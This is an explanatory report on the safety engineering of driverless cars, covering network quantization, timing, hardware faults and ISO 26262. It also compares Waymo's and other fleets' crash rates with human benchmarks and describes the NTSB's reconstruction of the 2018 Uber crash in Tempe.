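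*On the Road to Portability* (2024) reports that shrinking InterFuser, an end-to-end planner, from 52.9 to 26.3 million parameters lowered its driving score from 53.44 to 36.55. Developers would notice a drop that large. Smaller changes are more worrying because they can leave the average score almost unchanged.

### Storing numbers in 8 bits

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) gives the usual formula for quantization:

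ŵ = τ × min(max(round(w/τ), −2ⁿ⁻¹), 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)

Here w is the original number, n is the number of bits and τ is the step size. The formula divides w by τ, rounds to a whole number and replaces any result outside the available range with the nearest limit. For 8 bits, the range is −128 to 127. With a step of 0.01, 0.374 becomes 37, which stands for 0.37, and 5 becomes 127, which stands for only 1.27. In return, the 8-bit network needs a quarter of the memory it needed at 32 bits.

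Eight-bit storage is too coarse for some values, such as positions. If a car stores positions from −100 to 100 metres as signed 8-bit numbers, each step is 100/127, or about 0.79 metres. At 20 frames per second, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 7.5 centimetres between frames, so her stored position stays the same for about ten frames and then jumps by 0.79 metres. Her speed, calculated from one frame to the next, would be zero and then almost 16 metres per second. With 16 bits, the step shrinks to 3 millimetres, which is why developers keep such values at higher precision.

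A single extreme value can also make the scale too coarse for all the others. Que, Liu and Yao (2026), in *FALCON*, used a small, low-power board to run a network that maps the occupied space around a car. In one layer, the largest value was 206.6, although 99.9 percent of the values were below 6. Stretching the 8-bit range to cover 206.6 left most values with about five usable levels. Que and colleagues instead capped the range at 32, which gives steps of 0.25 and so about 24 levels between 0 and 6. On the board, the network reached 92.8 percent of the 32-bit version's accuracy.

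Rounding the values that pass between layers tends to be riskier than rounding the network's stored weights. In *BitTP* (2026), a language model that predicts pedestrians' paths still produced coherent paths with rounded weights. Rounding the values between layers made it produce repetitive phrases or endless output that never formed a path. Rounding errors can also build up over the steps of a plan. *PlanNetX* (2024) suggests this is why its planning network lost much of its accuracy at 8 bits but hardly any at 16.

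Developers therefore often mix precisions. *ASENA* (2026), a navigation system for robots, uses 8-bit numbers for most of its language model but leaves the first and last layers unchanged. A car's final network may thus contain several number formats, each of which developers chose using calibration data. If those data contain no night driving, the cut-off values may be wrong at night.

### The same average, different answers

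*MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for the speed of car computers, accepts a quantized vision network if it keeps 99 or 99.9 percent of the original's accuracy, depending on the network. Suppose the original detector finds 9,000 of the 10,000 road users in a test set, including 9 people in wheelchairs. The quantized version can miss 9 more road users and still meet the 99.9 percent threshold, so it could pass while missing all 9 of the people in wheelchairs. A score that averages over classes would show this loss only if wheelchair users were a separate class.

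New correct answers can also hide new errors. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) points out that a model can change 3 percent of its answers and keep the same accuracy if the two balance. In the example, the model could newly detect 150 road users and newly miss 150 others. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that compressed language models often match the original model's average performance while changing many individual answers.

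*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes research in which 4-bit quantization did the most harm where the original language model was already unsure. If the same holds for detectors, the half-hidden pedestrian is at particular risk, because her first detection had a confidence of only 0.6. If the car ignores anything below 0.5, a small drop would keep her off the object list for another frame or two.

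Even an unquantized network gives slightly different outputs on different hardware, so developers can't simply require identical outputs. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 16-bit floating-point form, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared a simulated 4-bit language model with the same model running on production software. The most likely next word differed at 0.20 percent of positions, the same rate as between two programs running the uncompressed model.

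This gives developers a baseline. If two runs of the original disagree on 0.2 percent of objects and the quantized version disagrees on 3 percent, quantization has caused most of the difference, and engineers can look through the objects that only one version detected. This comparison requires many inputs. *ASENA* compares its quantized and original models on 256. Even perfect agreement on all of them would be compatible with a disagreement rate of about 1 percent, which is one frame every 5 seconds at twenty frames a second.

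Developers should check a compressed model's confidence separately from its accuracy. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) found that compressed language models often remained confident in answers they now got wrong. Yet the standard measure of calibration error tended to improve under compression, most of all when the model had collapsed. The measure only compares confidence with accuracy, so a model that is almost never right and almost never confident scores well. Developers should therefore consider calibration error alongside accuracy.

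The safety margins of conformal prediction depend on this as well. If engineers measured the 99 errors behind their 1.2-metre circle on the original predictor, the 95 percent guarantee doesn't cover the quantized one. They have to measure the errors again on the version that runs in the car.

### Stopping at the line for ever

*A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) reports a small experiment on a network trained to steer a toy car in a simulator and then compressed in stages. Pruning cut the network from 73,986 parameters to 6,210. Each version attempted five tasks, eight times each: following a lane on a small loop, following one on a larger loop, avoiding crossing pedestrians, stopping at a stop sign and then driving on, and handling pedestrians and the stop sign together.

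| Version | Tasks passed (of 5) | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Original network at 8 bits | 5 | |
| Pruned, 32 bits | 0 | Leaves the lane, runs the stop line |
| Pruned and distilled, 32 bits | 5 | |
| Pruned and distilled, 16 bits | 5 | |
| Pruned and distilled, 8 bits | 3 | Stops at the line and never restarts |
| Pruned and distilled, 8 bits, with rounding simulated in training | 3 | Drives over the stop line |

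Distillation restored the pruned network's performance only in the situations that the distillation training covered. After learning to copy the original network on the combined task alone, the pruned network completed every run of both stop-sign tasks but no runs of the other three tasks.

The two 8-bit failures came from the same 32-bit network, which had passed every test. Irfan and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that stopping and restarting requires a sharp change in behaviour after a small change in input, so a little rounding can have a large effect, whereas lane keeping tolerates small errors.

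Judging the networks by how closely their actions matched the original's would have led to the wrong choices. The version that drove over the stop line looked better by that measure than the one that waited for ever, and the unpruned 8-bit network would have failed even though it passed all five tasks.

Irfan and colleagues used a network of only 6,210 parameters, a toy car with a top speed of 0.4 metres per second, and one set of compression tools. Larger networks may well cope better, as the unpruned one did. But the experiment shows that a compressed planner can drive differently from the original even when its outputs are close. Developers need to repeat their closed-loop tests on the final version, including scenes in which the car has to stop and set off again.

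### Late answers

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car travels 2 metres in 100 milliseconds. The delay in detecting a pedestrian can be longer than the processing time, because the car may first have to wait for its next image. If it takes an image every 100 milliseconds and needs another 100 to process it, a pedestrian who appears just after one image may go unnoticed for 200 milliseconds, while the car travels 4 metres.

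In 2018, Lin, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* that the whole process from image to decision should take at most 100 milliseconds, because the fastest human actions take 100 to 150 milliseconds. They built a driving system from the best published components of the time and found that ordinary processors were far too slow. Graphics processors (GPUs) made the slowest responses 169 times faster, and custom chips made them 93 times faster. Power consumption was a problem, because cooling the computer almost doubled it.

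Lin and colleagues also argued that engineers should judge a system by its slowest responses instead of its average, for example by the time within which it processes 99.99 percent of frames. Even this standard is lenient, because at ten frames a second it allows a late frame about every 17 minutes.

Chips have become much faster since, but delays still vary. Que and colleagues ran a standard image network 100,000 times on several computers with the same input each time, so any variation came from the computer. On their board, which uses a configurable chip called an FPGA, the slowest run took about 1.5 times as long as the median. On NVIDIA's Jetson Orin NX, a compact computer for robots and other machines, it took 4.4 times as long in the worst series of runs and 1.1 times in the best. On one data-centre GPU, it took 23.6 times as long. If the median on the Orin were 30 milliseconds, the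 slowest run in the worst series would take 132, which misses the limit. Neither an average nor a short test would show this. The Orin's slowest time kept rising the longer the researchers measured, and 100,000 frames are less than three hours of driving at ten frames a second.

Sharing a chip makes delays longer and less predictable. On one GPU, the slowest run went from 1.07 to 2.13 times the median time when another program shared the chip. In an older system described in *On Designing Computing Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), scene recognition took 120 milliseconds when it shared the GPU with the software that locates the car, and 77 milliseconds after that software was moved to another chip. A network's timing when it runs alone is therefore a poor guide to its timing in a working car.

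Proving an upper limit on processing time requires a fixed amount of work per frame. One step of Que and colleagues' system takes about 930,000 clock cycles whatever the scene, or 4.7 milliseconds at 200 million cycles a second. That proven time excludes fetching data from memory. With fetching included, the step typically took 52.5 milliseconds, more than ten times as long, and up to 88.7 milliseconds when other programs were using the memory heavily.

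Que and colleagues added a timer that handles frames that would miss the deadline by sending out the previous map of occupied space, shifted to account for the car's own movement and marked as out of date. In a test of 300,000 frames, every output arrived within 110.2 milliseconds. The planner therefore never waits for long, but a pedestrian who first appears in the late frame isn't on the old map. The test also used a stand-in workload rather than their full system, which needs about 1.3 seconds per frame, more than the 1.2 seconds available in the pedestrian example.

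Large models have an even bigger timing problem. Before quantization, *ASENA*'s navigation model took 2,735 milliseconds to produce an output on a Jetson AGX Thor, a newer NVIDIA computer. A car at 10 metres per second covers 27 metres in that time. The delay is acceptable for the robot that the model steers, but a car with a similarly slow vision-language-action planner would need a faster system to handle emergencies.

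### One flipped bit

Cosmic radiation and low voltage can flip a bit in a chip without causing permanent damage. The effect depends on which bit flips. In 32-bit floating-point form, a number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and 23 for its digits. For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01111110, or 126. The format subtracts 127 from this, which gives 2⁻¹. Flipping the first exponent bit changes 126 to 254, so the number becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last digit bit changes 0.5 to about 0.50000006.

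Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, injected thousands of such faults into a simulated accelerator running four image-recognition networks. In one case, a fault made a network classify a truck as a bird. Only flips in the high-order bits changed the networks' answers, and number formats that can hold very large values were the most vulnerable. In the AlexNet network, faults in the arithmetic circuits led to 0.42 wrong answers per billion hours with a 32-bit format that had a range of about ±2 million, compared with 0.002 with a 32-bit format that had a range of ±32.

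Engineers count such failures in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. Memory on a 16-nanometre chip has a raw rate of about 20.49 FIT per megabit, the figure used in *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021). At that rate, the 784-kilobyte buffer in Li and colleagues' simulated accelerator, which holds about 6.3 megabits, has about 129 bit flips per billion hours. Most of these flips are harmless in a large network. Li and colleagues calculated a failure rate of 0.2 FIT for this buffer with AlexNet but 87 FIT with a much smaller network, in which about 70 percent of the flips changed the answer.

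One defence that takes little computation is to record the normal range of values in each layer, add a margin of 10 percent, and raise an alarm when a value falls outside it. This caught 92.5 percent of the faults that would have changed an answer. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025), by the same researchers, compiles later studies. In those that give a figure, the share of injected faults that reached the output ranged from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 96. The studies used different kinds of fault, so the figures can't be used to rank the networks.

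### Searching for the faults that matter

A wrong output in one frame rarely makes a car crash. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulation. They injected 5,000 random faults over several weeks, and none caused a hazard. About 2 percent of the single-bit faults altered the car's controls without warning, but the software recovered each time because it recalculates its outputs many times a second and smooths them. Another 7 percent made the computer crash or hang, which Jha and colleagues expect a backup computer to handle.

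After 5,000 trials without a hazard, the true rate could still be as high as 0.06 percent, and random testing is slow to find the faults that do cause hazards. Jha and colleagues therefore built a statistical model of how an error in one part of the software affects the other parts and, in the end, the car's motion. For each scene, they calculated a safety margin by subtracting the distance the car needed to stop from the distance it could travel without hitting anything. They counted a fault as critical if the margin was positive without it and zero or negative with it.

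The researchers had 98,400 candidate faults, each of which set one output of the software to its minimum or maximum. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days. The statistical model selected 561 in under 4 hours, and 460 of those caused hazards when simulated. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes. In one, another car cut in on a motorway and reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault at that moment raised the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car could no longer stop in time. Engineers can use such scenes to test their safeguards. But these faults are far more extreme than a typical flipped bit, so the results don't show how often radiation would cause a crash.

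Faults in a network's stored weights last longer, because the network uses the same weights for every frame. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits at a time in the weights of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in simulated drives. Randomly chosen bits caused no collisions. When they searched for the most harmful bits and flipped them at a dangerous moment, 85.5 percent of the drives ended in a collision. With the same search but random timing, the figure was 80.5 percent, so the choice of bits mattered much more than the timing.

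The difference between flipping random bits and flipping chosen ones suggests that radiation is a small danger here but a deliberate attack on the memory could be a large one. Zhao and colleagues used pairs of flips because standard error-correcting memory can't repair them, though this is true only when both flips are in the same memory word. Even then, the memory detects the error, so the car could reload its weights or stop.

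Simulated faults may also miss effects of the real electronics. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test rig that connects the actual driving computer to a simulated road. While the computer drives, the rig flips bits in its processors and delays its sensor data.

### Integrity levels and spare computers

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, requires more effort against such faults when the risk is higher. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily somebody could prevent the harm. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only normal quality management.

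The pedestrian example leads to level D because a computer that delivers its object list too late could kill somebody, the car meets pedestrians on most journeys, and nobody on board is ready to brake. In a Level 2 car, an attentive driver might brake, which could justify a lower level than D. But *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) gives late perception the worst rating for controllability, on the grounds that a driver couldn't take over in time.

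Li and colleagues (2025) state that, for level D, the chip running the network must have a failure rate below 10 FIT from flipped bits, and the accelerator is only one part of that chip. Ten FIT is one failure per 100 million hours. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would have one failure about every 1,000 days. The small network in the 2017 experiments, with 87 FIT from a single buffer, would far exceed the limit without protection. The standard also sets targets for the share of dangerous faults that safeguards must cover, including faults that stay hidden until a second one occurs.

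Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. The check bits protect data while it is stored in memory, but they don't protect a calculation in progress.

To catch errors in calculations, engineers can use lockstep processors. Two processor cores carry out the same instructions, and a circuit compares their results at every step. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, and the system can restart or switch to a backup. With three cores, it can take the majority result and carry on. Lockstep suits the small processors that send the final braking and steering commands. Duplicating an entire accelerator takes much more power and chip area. It could also cause needless alarms about faults that don't affect the network's output. In Li and colleagues'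 experiments with AlexNet, about 84 percent of the faults disappeared before the last layer.

A spare computer covers larger failures, such as a crash of the main one. It needs its own power supply, its own connection to the brakes and at least enough sensor data to stop the car safely. It also needs to take over quickly. If it takes 0.2 seconds to detect the failure and switch, a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres with neither computer in control.

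These measures ensure the computer carries out its instructions correctly. They don't make the network better at recognising people, and its ordinary mistakes are far more common than hardware faults. A detector that processes 20 frames a second and gets only one frame in 10,000 wrong still makes about 7 mistakes an hour, while the limit for hardware failures is one per 100 million hours. Most of those mistakes are harmless, as are most flipped bits. If the network misses a pedestrian, two lockstep processors will produce the same wrong output, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

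## Crash rates of driverless fleets

A fleet's crash rate is its number of crashes per mile driven. Unlike a simulated crash rate, it doesn't depend on a model of how other people drive. Researchers compare it with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. The comparison is difficult because the worst crashes are rare and companies report crashes under different rules than human drivers do.

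### How many miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the American research institute RAND, asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven.

If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per mile, their number over n miles follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of no deaths is then e^(−λn). For 95 percent confidence, a fleet with the human death rate must have only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

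- e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20, or about 3.0
- n = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles

A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the fleet would need about 435 million miles. It would need 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate close to the human one to within 20 percent, and would kill about 96 people over that distance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet could show that it injures fewer people after about 4 million miles without an injury.

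Waymo's total driverless mileage rose from 220.6 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June, or about 3.9 million miles a week. At that pace, driving another 275 million miles would take about 70 weeks, and few developers would leave their software unchanged for that long. Jang's (2026) paper on insurance pricing, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each software release as an abrupt change in the risk.

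Updates therefore undermine the assumption of a constant crash rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), which received funding from the car supplier Continental, lists a constant rate and independence between events among the assumptions behind the mileage targets in ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for functional insufficiencies. Crashes may not be independent either, because every car in a fleet may run the same software. If a release handles a common type of roadworks badly, several cars may crash within days of each other, and the Poisson formula will understate the uncertainty.

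### The federal crash reports

US crash data for these fleets come from reports required by the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2021, mainly to find defects. Companies must report a crash if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. The early versions of the order covered deaths, trips to hospital, tow-aways, airbag deployments and crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists, as well as minor property damage and any physical contact with the car.

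An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set minimum levels of property damage for reporting a crash, closer to those at which human drivers must report one to the police. In comments to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) said it was unclear whether the new data would match police reports. It also asked for monthly mileage by location, a single up-to-date record for each crash and a ban on blacking out entire crash descriptions.

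Even an apparently objective entry, such as whether a car was towed, can mislead about how severe a crash was, because companies tow an automated car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

### The insurance institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by IIHS researchers that IIHS also funded, used the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Many of the 1,692 records were duplicates, partly because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both filed reports on Cruise's crashes. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened under manual control or weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a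 car. They also excluded two with no usable description, which left 736.

The crash figures for human drivers come from police reports, which leave out most minor contacts. For each of the 736 incidents, the researchers therefore asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't carry a well-known company's name. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo's cars, and in 64 of those the car had no human driver.

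Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over 49.96 million miles without a human driver. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Both rates exclude interstates and freeways. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49 for human drivers.

The standard deviation of a Poisson count is roughly its square root, which is 8 for 64 crashes. The 95 percent confidence interval is 64 ± 1.96 × 8, or about 48 to 80 crashes. Dividing by the mileage gives 0.97 to 1.6 crashes per million miles, so even the upper end is less than half the human rate.

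This interval accounts only for chance, and the researchers' judgement about police reports affects the result much more. Counting all 372 of Waymo's driverless incidents would have given a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite cases would have given 0.5. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate if 139 of the 308 incidents the researchers rejected, nearly half, should have been counted.

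So many mistakes seem unlikely. Across all companies, the federal data record police involvement in 16 percent of the rejected incidents. Adding that share of Waymo's rejected incidents to its total would raise its rate to about 2.3, still 44 percent below the human rate. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often is therefore strong, but the figure of 68 percent is less certain.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 3 percent higher according to the study and 4 percent higher according to IIHS's press release. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the figure gives almost no information about how safe the cars are there.

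The study also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 percent less often, but that difference could be due to chance. They crashed with cyclists 19 percent more often, but there were only three such crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 percent below the human rate to 269 percent above it.

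### Waymo's own figures and insurance claims

Waymo publishes a larger comparison that it carries out itself. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than its human benchmark and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, 86 percent fewer than the 65 the benchmark predicts. This larger sample mostly resolves the uncertainty about cyclists.

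The comparison builds on research by Waymo's own staff, including a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's latest figures, 15 such crashes caused injuries, compared with 404 expected at the benchmark rate. The reduction for rear-end crashes is much smaller, with 88 compared with an expected 169, perhaps because a car can do little to stop others from driving into it.

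Insurance claims offer another check, because they don't depend on what companies tell NHTSA or what drivers tell the police. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to study liability claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's driverless miles. Several of the researchers also worked on Waymo's crash research, and Waymo published the report. According to Jang's paper on insurance pricing, other people made nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. The claim rates were 88 and 92 percent lower, respectively, than for human drivers in the same areas.

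The reduction in injury claims implies that human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims where Waymo had two. With so few claims, the 95 percent interval for Waymo's count extends to about 7, which would still be a reduction of about 70 percent. The study also compared Waymo with recent car models, which often have features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

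### What is known about deaths

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a Level 4 vehicle in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. This is weak evidence that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. In their data on human drivers, 2.2 vehicles were involved in a fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would include 1.1 such vehicles on average, with a one in three chance (e^(−1.1)) of none.

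Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone, so its page combines them with serious injuries. Its percentages imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so at most about 3 were fatal. The IIHS study's human rate would give about 6 fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had none or one, the difference would be statistically significant, but if it had two or three, the difference could be due to chance.

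Waymo argues that its cars avoid drunk driving, distraction and speeding, which are the main causes of fatal crashes. This makes a lower death rate likely, but the cars may also cause deaths in ways that human drivers rarely do.

### Which human drivers, and on which roads

The average human crash rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a driverless car can beat it and still crash more often than a competent driver. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

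Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. If these shares applied to all crashes and never overlapped, removing those crashes but keeping all the miles would lower the IIHS benchmark from 4.06 to roughly 1.9. Waymo's 1.28 would still be about a third lower. Drunk drivers account for a smaller share of minor crashes, so the alcohol figure probably makes this a harsh test for Waymo. But the remaining drivers aren't all skilled, so this rough calculation doesn't settle how Waymo's cars compare with a good driver.

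Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by removing Waymo's minor crashes. Waymo instead raises the human injury crash rate, assuming that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct the human rate of airbag-deployment crashes for underreporting, yet it still finds that its cars have 82 percent fewer of them.

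The choice of streets makes a larger difference in some cities. The table gives injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS data end in 2024, while Waymo's run to June 2026 and include Atlanta in the total.

| Area | Waymo's cars, IIHS | Human drivers, IIHS | Waymo's cars, Waymo | Human drivers, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
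| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| All areas | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes is large enough to explain the gap between the two human benchmarks. In San Francisco, the correction would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9, and Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high. The main reason is probably that IIHS used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes per mile.

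Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because a taxi service in a city centre shouldn't be compared with driving in quiet suburbs. But with such a large adjustment, the result depends heavily on how well Waymo models local risk. Comparing Waymo's own injury rate with the lower IIHS benchmark gives a cautious estimate of a 55 percent reduction overall and 47 percent in San Francisco.

Neither comparison covers freeways. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them during the IIHS study period, and Waymo says it still has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Leaving freeways out is fair because IIHS and Waymo remove both freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human data. But about 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data happened on freeways, and results from city streets can't show how the cars would handle merging at high speed.

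The cars are also often empty, so fewer people can get hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. In data from several companies, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28 percent of driverless crashes, 44 percent of driverless crashes with passengers in the automated car, and 66 percent of crashes involving human-driven cars only. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the difference in injury rates per crash between driverless and human-driven cars. They can't explain the lower rate of airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

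### Company data and changing software

Critics may reasonably distrust a company that measures its own safety. Waymo points out that the law requires it to report crashes and that anyone can download its data and repeat the calculations. A Waymo spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the IIHS study confirmed the company's earlier analyses.

The IIHS study is valuable support, but it also relies on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. A mistake in the mileage is unlikely to change the conclusion, because Waymo would have to overstate its miles about threefold to hide a crash rate as high as the human one. The descriptions are a more realistic concern. Jang used a language model to classify companies' written accounts of crashes and checked the results against the recorded points of contact. The points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle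 in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the written accounts.

Another objection is that Waymo combines crash data from all its software versions. If a faulty release tripled the rate of injury crashes for two weeks, the fleet would have about 16 such crashes instead of 5, but the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles. Waymo replies that dividing the data by version would make comparisons less precise, that most of its miles are recent, and that it evaluates each release separately before using it.

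The percentages in successive editions of Waymo's page imply about 156 injury crashes through March 2026 and 183 through June. If Waymo didn't substantially revise its earlier counts, its cars had about 27 injury crashes in the 50.7 million miles between those dates, or about 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to March. This partial check gives no sign that the cars became less safe that spring, though several releases may have been in use.

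Injury crashes are frequent enough to reveal a serious problem with a software release fairly quickly. If Waymo's entire fleet used one release for four weeks, it would have about 10 injury crashes at the usual rate and about 21 at double that rate. Waymo would probably notice the difference. Fatal crashes are too rare for Waymo to find out in the same way whether a release had doubled the risk of death.

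### Fleets that don't publish their mileage

These results don't apply to other companies. Zoox, which Amazon owns, had 10 crashes in the IIHS study that a person would probably or possibly have reported to the police, but IIHS could not calculate a crash rate without the company's mileage. The rate would be 10 crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate, if Zoox's cars drove 1 million miles, but 0.5 if they drove 20 million. IIHS also could not calculate a rate for Cruise, which had 50 such crashes, 41 of them without a human driver in the car, and stopped its driverless service in October 2023. Reports of incidents with AI systems can't be converted into rates either when nobody publishes usage counts.

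Tesla started its robotaxi service in 2025, after the study period. The Standing General Order also covers Level 2 systems like the driver assistance in Tesla's ordinary cars, but crashes with those systems reflect the human supervisor's performance as well as the software's, so they can't be used to measure a driverless crash rate. Chinese fleets such as Baidu's are even harder to assess from American data, because the order covers only US public roads. A fair comparison would need their mileage, a complete list of their crashes, and the criteria for including a crash.

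Researchers can compare types of crash even without mileage data. Jang did this for all companies that report to NHTSA and found that crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, and crashes involving only one vehicle, each made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck.

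These shares can't show which fleet is safer, because a company with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same shares. They also mostly describe Waymo. Its cars account for 79 percent of the driverless crashes under Jang's broader definition, which includes cars with a remote operator, and nearly all under the stricter one.

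## Crash investigations and recalls

Investigators reconstruct individual crashes from the cars' logs and videos because a crash rate, even a low one, doesn't explain why crashes happen. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, looks for the probable causes of accidents and doesn't assign blame. A recall report is much shorter than an NTSB report. The company responsible for the system writes it to notify NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. For driverless fleets, the remedy is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the report.

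### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 71 km/h on a lit road in Tempe, Arizona. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 63 km/h, and she died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's logs.

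The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The car could have stopped in about 28 metres at the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane |
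| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moves along the car's own lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions. Without them it couldn't calculate her speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When the label stayed the same, the software assigned her the usual goal for that kind of road user, which for a vehicle or bicycle was to continue along its lane. It didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. Her positions alone would have shown that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

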